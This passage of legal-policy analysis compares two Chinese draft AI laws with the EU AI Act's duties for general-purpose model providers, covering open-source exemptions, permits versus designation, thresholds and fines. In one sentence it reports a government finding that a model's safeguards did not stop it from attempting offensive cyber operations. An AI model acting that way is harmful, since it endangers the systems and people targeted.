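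Han's argument about control justifies the narrow exception in Article 90, but not Article 95. A developer cannot supervise people who download its model, but it can test the model before publishing it. Testing matters more for an open model because nobody can recall the weights after release. Webster cites a US and British government analysis which found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, although it and other top Chinese models were well behind the best American models in such abilities. Under Article 95, a company could avoid a duty to look for such problems by giving the model away.

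The homework company would also be worse off, because if it used a free open model for a paid chatbot, it would have to assess the risks itself, and the law would not require the model's developer to help. A better rule would keep the exemption for hobbyists and small projects but require the largest models to be tested before release. The CASS team's version 2.0 is more cautious. According to Zhou Hui, it lets providers of free and open-source AI reduce or avoid liability only under certain conditions.

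Article 95 also excludes scientific research. Han explains that otherwise many university laboratories would have to carry out risk assessments and meet data quality rules. Under Han's test, the law covers development only if the resulting product or service eventually reaches a third party or the public. A company could keep a very powerful model for its own researchers and argue that it was doing scientific research. The model might still leak, or cause damage while in use inside the company, so this gap deserves as much attention as the one for open source.

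### Permission first or designation later

The two drafts differ most clearly on when the state should step in. The CASS draft requires a company to get a permit before it develops or provides anything on the negative list. The Scholars' Draft, as Wang and colleagues describe it, lets a company develop its AI without prior approval and imposes the stricter duties only after the authorities designate it as critical.

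Both sides say they want to spare ordinary companies. Zhang argues from China's position as a "leading chaser" in AI, ahead of most countries but behind the United States. Zhang quotes a line from official speeches that failing to develop is the greatest insecurity, and argues that stricter duties for a few critical systems would ease the burden on everyone else. Zhang adds that the authorities could avoid treating all AI alike because they could keep adjusting the categories.

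Zhou Hui argues in the symposium that AI changes too quickly for reliable risk grades, and that unclear grading standards would disrupt companies' business plans and raise their costs. With a negative list, a company would at least know in advance whether it needed permission. Version 2.0 also reduces the duties outside the list, where only providers with enough users now have to file.

Zhou is right that "a certain level" is a poor basis for planning a training run that may be very expensive. But a negative list with an entry for "large foundation models" would be just as vague. Under designation, a company could release a model without waiting up to two months for an answer, but officials might not examine the model until millions of people had started to use it.

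That drawback matters more if new models bring unfamiliar dangers. Zhao Jingwu, another co-author of the Scholars' Draft, and Zhou Ruijue wrote in the symposium that the risks were becoming stable and easy to classify, even as stronger systems such as Sora and Claude appeared. If they were right, officials could reasonably wait and see. Events of the past two years have weakened that view. Webster recounts how Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model after using it to find longstanding software vulnerabilities. That danger called for action before general release.

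For the most powerful models, the CASS approach looks safer, while designation makes more sense for products that companies can change or withdraw. The CASS team has kept its approach in *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, which still combines permits and registration around a negative list. Legislators could also combine the two systems. Under Article 49 of the Scholars' Draft, companies must obtain a licence wherever another law or administrative regulation requires one, so a separate rule could require permits for the largest models and leave the rest to designation.

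## How do the drafts compare with the EU's rules?

The EU's AI Act also puts duties on companies that make foundation models, which it calls general-purpose AI models. Unlike the two Chinese drafts, it is binding law, and it sets a numerical threshold for its stricter duties. The three texts differ most over open models. The developer of a large open model faces the EU's strictest duties and would face the CASS draft's ordinary duties, but the Scholars' Draft would impose none.

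### What the EU requires

The Act places these duties on a model's "provider". Teichmann (2026) explains in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* that a provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and makes it available, free or for a fee. An EU provider is therefore usually the company that the Chinese drafts call the developer.

The European Commission's text of *Article 53* sets four main duties for providers of general-purpose models:

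- Keep technical documentation on how the company trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found. The company must hand this over if national authorities or the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, ask for it.
- Give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits, and to meet their own duties.
- Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
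- Publish a summary of the content used for training.

Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning their unusual capabilities could cause large-scale harm. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, the law presumes a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The Commission can also designate models below this threshold, and can change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

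The company itself must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will, according to *Chapter V*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the relevant articles. A company that has planned a very large training run may therefore have to notify the Commission before the run ends.

A company can also contest the presumption that its model poses systemic risk by showing from the model's capabilities that it does not, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). That article summarises the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which set out how the Commission interprets these rules.

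Article 55 sets out the added duties. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists them as evaluating the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave); assessing and reducing systemic risks; handling and reporting serious incidents; and securing the model against attack.

These rules also apply to Chinese companies. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines counts a download as placing a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Purely internal use can also count if the model is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

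Companies can voluntarily follow the 2025 Code of Practice to show that they comply. According to a European Commission FAQ, the code's safety and security chapter turns the general duty to manage risk into specific measures, including examining how autonomously a model can act. Companies that do not follow the code must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance.

### Where EU enforcement stands in late 2026

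The EU's duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a company for breaking the rules intentionally or negligently, for giving misleading information, or for refusing access to a model that officials want to evaluate. Before imposing a fine, it must send the company its preliminary findings and hear the company's side. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

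In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the "Digital Omnibus on AI", formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The amendments leave the duties, compute threshold and fines for general-purpose models unchanged, but they change the status of the code. The Commission could previously approve a code through a formal legal act, but now it only publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate. According to the preamble, codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption that a company complies, so following the code is good evidence of compliance but doesn't guarantee it.

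A larger change is that the AI Office alone now supervises most AI systems built on a model made by the same company or corporate group. In the homework example, it would supervise the model company's own chat app, while a national authority would normally supervise the homework company. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can enter business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff.

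### The three texts side by side

Most of the entries for the Scholars' Draft apply only to critical AI, its class for large foundation models and other important systems.

| | Model AI Law 1.0 | Scholars' Draft | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Foundation model developers, even those with no public product | Developers and providers of critical AI | Providers that place a general-purpose model on the EU market |
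| **Threshold** | None | "A certain level" of compute, parameters and scale of use | None for basic duties; over 10²⁵ training operations for the presumption of systemic risk |
| **Assessment** | Security test before release; evaluations under national regulations | Before release, then at least yearly | Documented testing; adversarial testing and risk assessment for systemic-risk models |
| **Reports to the regulator** | Providers file services and report incidents | Registration, yearly assessment, incidents | Documentation on request; notification and serious incidents for systemic-risk models |
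| **Public reporting** | Yearly social responsibility report | Security risks, to users | Summary of training content |
| **Outside supervision** | Independent body made up mainly of outsiders | Official assessments, random inspections and tests | Commission can demand access to evaluate a model |
| **Help to downstream firms** | Help them meet their duties | Contract on permitted use, risks and liability | Information on abilities and limits |
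| **Training data and copyright** | Data management system; general duty to respect intellectual property | Some use without permission or payment, if the source is marked | Copyright policy that respects opt-outs |
| **Open source** | No exemption | Excluded if free and open-source | Exempt from documentation duties, unless the model has systemic risk |
| **Maximum fine** | 50 million yuan or 4% of revenue | 50 million yuan or 5% of revenue | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |

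The threshold matters most to a company planning a new model. In the EU, the company can estimate how much compute it will need and work out whether the stricter duties are likely to apply, whereas under the Scholars' Draft it would have to wait for a notice. A dangerous model can still fall below the EU's compute threshold, and the Commission would then have to identify and designate it. But a threshold combined with a power to designate is better than that power alone, because most companies would know which duties applied to them.

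The three texts also differ in who receives information. The EU's rules, like the Scholars' Draft, direct it mostly to officials, since the summary that the EU requires companies to publish covers training data rather than dangers. None of the three texts expressly requires companies to publish safety test results.

The EU gives authors and publishers more control over copyrighted work than Zhang and Yang's draft does. In the EU, they can reserve their rights, which in effect opts their work out of training, and a model company must have a policy for identifying and respecting those reservations. Article 24 of the draft has no opt-out. It would let a developer train on copyrighted material without permission or payment if the use differs from the material's original purpose, does not interfere with its normal use and does not unreasonably harm the owner. The developer would have to mark the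 source conspicuously. This is manageable for a few licensed archives, but language models are trained on an enormous number of web pages, and Article 24 does not specify what a conspicuous mark would look like for them.

The EU's rules and the Scholars' Draft would give different kinds of help to companies that build on a model. The EU's basic requirement is that the model's developer give these companies information. If a company makes a high-risk system, which might well include a chatbot that marks exams, the amended Act also requires a written agreement with the model's supplier covering information, technical access and other assistance. Suppliers of open-source tools are exempt unless the tool is a general-purpose model. Article 90 of the Scholars' Draft requires a contract too, mainly about permission, limits and liability. A company could therefore know what it was liable for but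 lack the access it needed to test the model.

The EU treats open source more sensibly than either draft does. A small developer that publishes its model under a suitable licence is exempt from the first two duties in Article 53, but still needs a copyright policy and a summary of its training data. Teichmann justifies the lighter treatment on the grounds that the developer loses control over what others do with the model, and Han Xuzhi makes a similar argument for the exclusion in the Scholars' Draft. The EU exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, for which testing matters most.

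### One open model under each text

Suppose a Chinese company with yearly revenue of 10 billion yuan trains a model using 3×10²⁵ operations and publishes the weights for anyone to download free, including people in the EU.

In the EU, the model is at three times the threshold, so the law presumes systemic risk and the open-source exemption does not apply. The company must meet all four basic duties, notify the Commission and carry out the added duties on testing, risk, incidents and cybersecurity. Because it is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative there. It could try to rebut the presumption, but it would need evidence about what the model can do, and offering the model for free would not help.

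The maximum fine would be 3% of 10 billion yuan, or 300 million yuan. The alternative limit of €15 million would be higher only if a euro cost more than 20 yuan, far above recent exchange rates.

**Under the Model AI Law 1.0**, the six duties for foundation model developers would apply regardless of the model's size or open release, including the outside body and the yearly report, and the company would have to test the model's security before release. DigiChina's translation defines a provider as anyone who offers AI to the public, even without a commercial purpose, so publishing the weights would probably make the company a provider as well. It would then have to file within 10 working days, submit a self-assessment and carry out an audit at least every two years. If the regulator had put such models on the negative list, the company would instead have needed a permit before it began training.

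On a literal reading of the Chinese definition of a developer, however, publishing the model could free the company from the six duties.

For a serious violation, the percentage limit on fines would be 4%, or 400 million yuan, eight times the draft's alternative limit of 50 million yuan.

Under the Scholars' Draft, a company whose model counted as free and open-source would have no duties and could not be fined. But if the law does not apply to the model, the company presumably cannot rely on Article 24 either, and would have to defend its use of copyrighted training data under ordinary copyright law. The drafters are unlikely to have wanted to give open-source developers less protection than commercial ones.

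This draft has the highest percentage limit, but its exclusion also makes it the most likely to let the company pay nothing. If the company lost the exclusion, for example by charging cloud companies to host the model, the limit would be 5%, or 500 million yuan. The company would also have to assess the model before release, and the critical AI duties would apply once the authorities designated it.

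Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine a company for a first breach if the breach was intentional or negligent. Both Chinese drafts would usually give the company a chance to correct the problem first, but they would also fine the managers responsible, whereas Article 101 allows fines only on providers.

### Did the drafters copy the EU?

The dates leave room for influence, though more for the Scholars' Draft than for the first CASS draft. The EU dates below come from europeansources.info:

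- **14 June 2023:** The European Parliament adopts its negotiating position, which includes duties for providers of "foundation models".
- **August 2023:** The CASS team publishes the Model AI Law 1.0.
- **9 December 2023:** EU negotiators reach a deal, which adds the 10²⁵ threshold.
- **13 March 2024:** The Parliament approves the agreed text.
- **16 March 2024:** Zhang Linghan and colleagues publish the Scholars' Draft.
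- **12 July 2024:** The EU publishes the final Act.

The CASS team could have read the Parliament's position, but not the later deal that put the most powerful models in a separate class. Zhang's group had three months to study that deal. Its draft came out three days after the final vote, too soon to respond to the vote itself, but the main points were well known by then.

The drafts' wording is better evidence of European influence than their dates. In the CASS draft, the clearest signs of that influence are outside Article 43, which covers foundation models. Article 35 would require providers to tell people that they are dealing with an AI unless this is clear from the situation. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal had almost the same rule and exception. The duties for AI on the negative list, such as technical documentation, quality management and human control, also resemble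 the EU's rules for high-risk systems. But Article 43 itself largely follows China's Personal Information Protection Law. Article 53 of the EU Act has no counterpart to Article 43's requirements to set up an outside body and stop serving serious violators.

The Scholars' Draft shows stronger signs of borrowing from the EU Act in its treatment of foundation models. Its criteria of compute, parameters and scale of use closely resemble some of those the EU Act gives the Commission for designating a model. Both texts also make exceptions for personal use, scientific research, military AI and open source, although the EU's open-source exception is much narrower.

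Once a model counts as critical, however, the duties closely follow China's own rules, the State Council's 2021 regulations on critical information infrastructure. Those regulations already require operators to plan safeguards alongside the system, set up a specialised security unit, assess risks every year and report mergers or closures. This explains why some of the duties fit foundation models awkwardly. A power company, unlike a model company, knows from the start that its plant will be critical.

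Sorting AI by risk, often thought of as the EU's main idea, also has a source in Chinese law. Both drafts classify AI by its importance to economic and social development and by the harm it could cause, and China's Data Security Law of 2021 classifies data by nearly the same criteria. Chinese regulators also already use filing and permits.

The limits on fines are mixed evidence of EU influence. The Scholars' Draft takes its 5% limit, and most of the surrounding wording, from China's Personal Information Protection Law. The CASS draft's 4% limit matches the one in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), though this may be a coincidence. The GDPR also influenced the Chinese privacy law, so some European ideas could have reached the drafts through Chinese statutes.

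Both drafts relied mainly on Chinese law for the duties of foundation model companies, so neither is simply a copy of the EU's rules. The Scholars' Draft probably borrowed part of its test for which models to regulate from the EU, and the CASS team probably borrowed some general duties for AI systems.

### What the Chinese drafters would and would not borrow

The two groups disagree about risk categories, the central feature of the EU's system. Zhou Hui argues that AI changes too fast to be graded reliably by risk, which is in effect an argument against adopting the EU's categories. Zhang Linghan would keep risk categories but let officials adjust them.

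Zhou's objection is partly right about the EU's rules, because their compute threshold will quickly become outdated unless the Commission updates it. But Zhou also wants certainty for businesses, and the EU's rules give them more of it than a negative list that nobody has written yet.

Zhang thinks China is still trying to catch up with the United States, which is a reason to keep developers' duties light. This view helps explain why the Scholars' Draft is more lenient than the EU towards open-source developers. Han Xuzhi's defence of excluding them from the rules goes well beyond anything the EU accepted for its largest models.

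The drafters also looked outside the EU, as Cheng Ying's American and British examples show. The EU's rules offer little help with Cheng's aim of easing the liability burden on service providers. Article 53 moves part of the compliance work to the companies that control the technology, but it does not settle who must compensate a person harmed by a faulty model.
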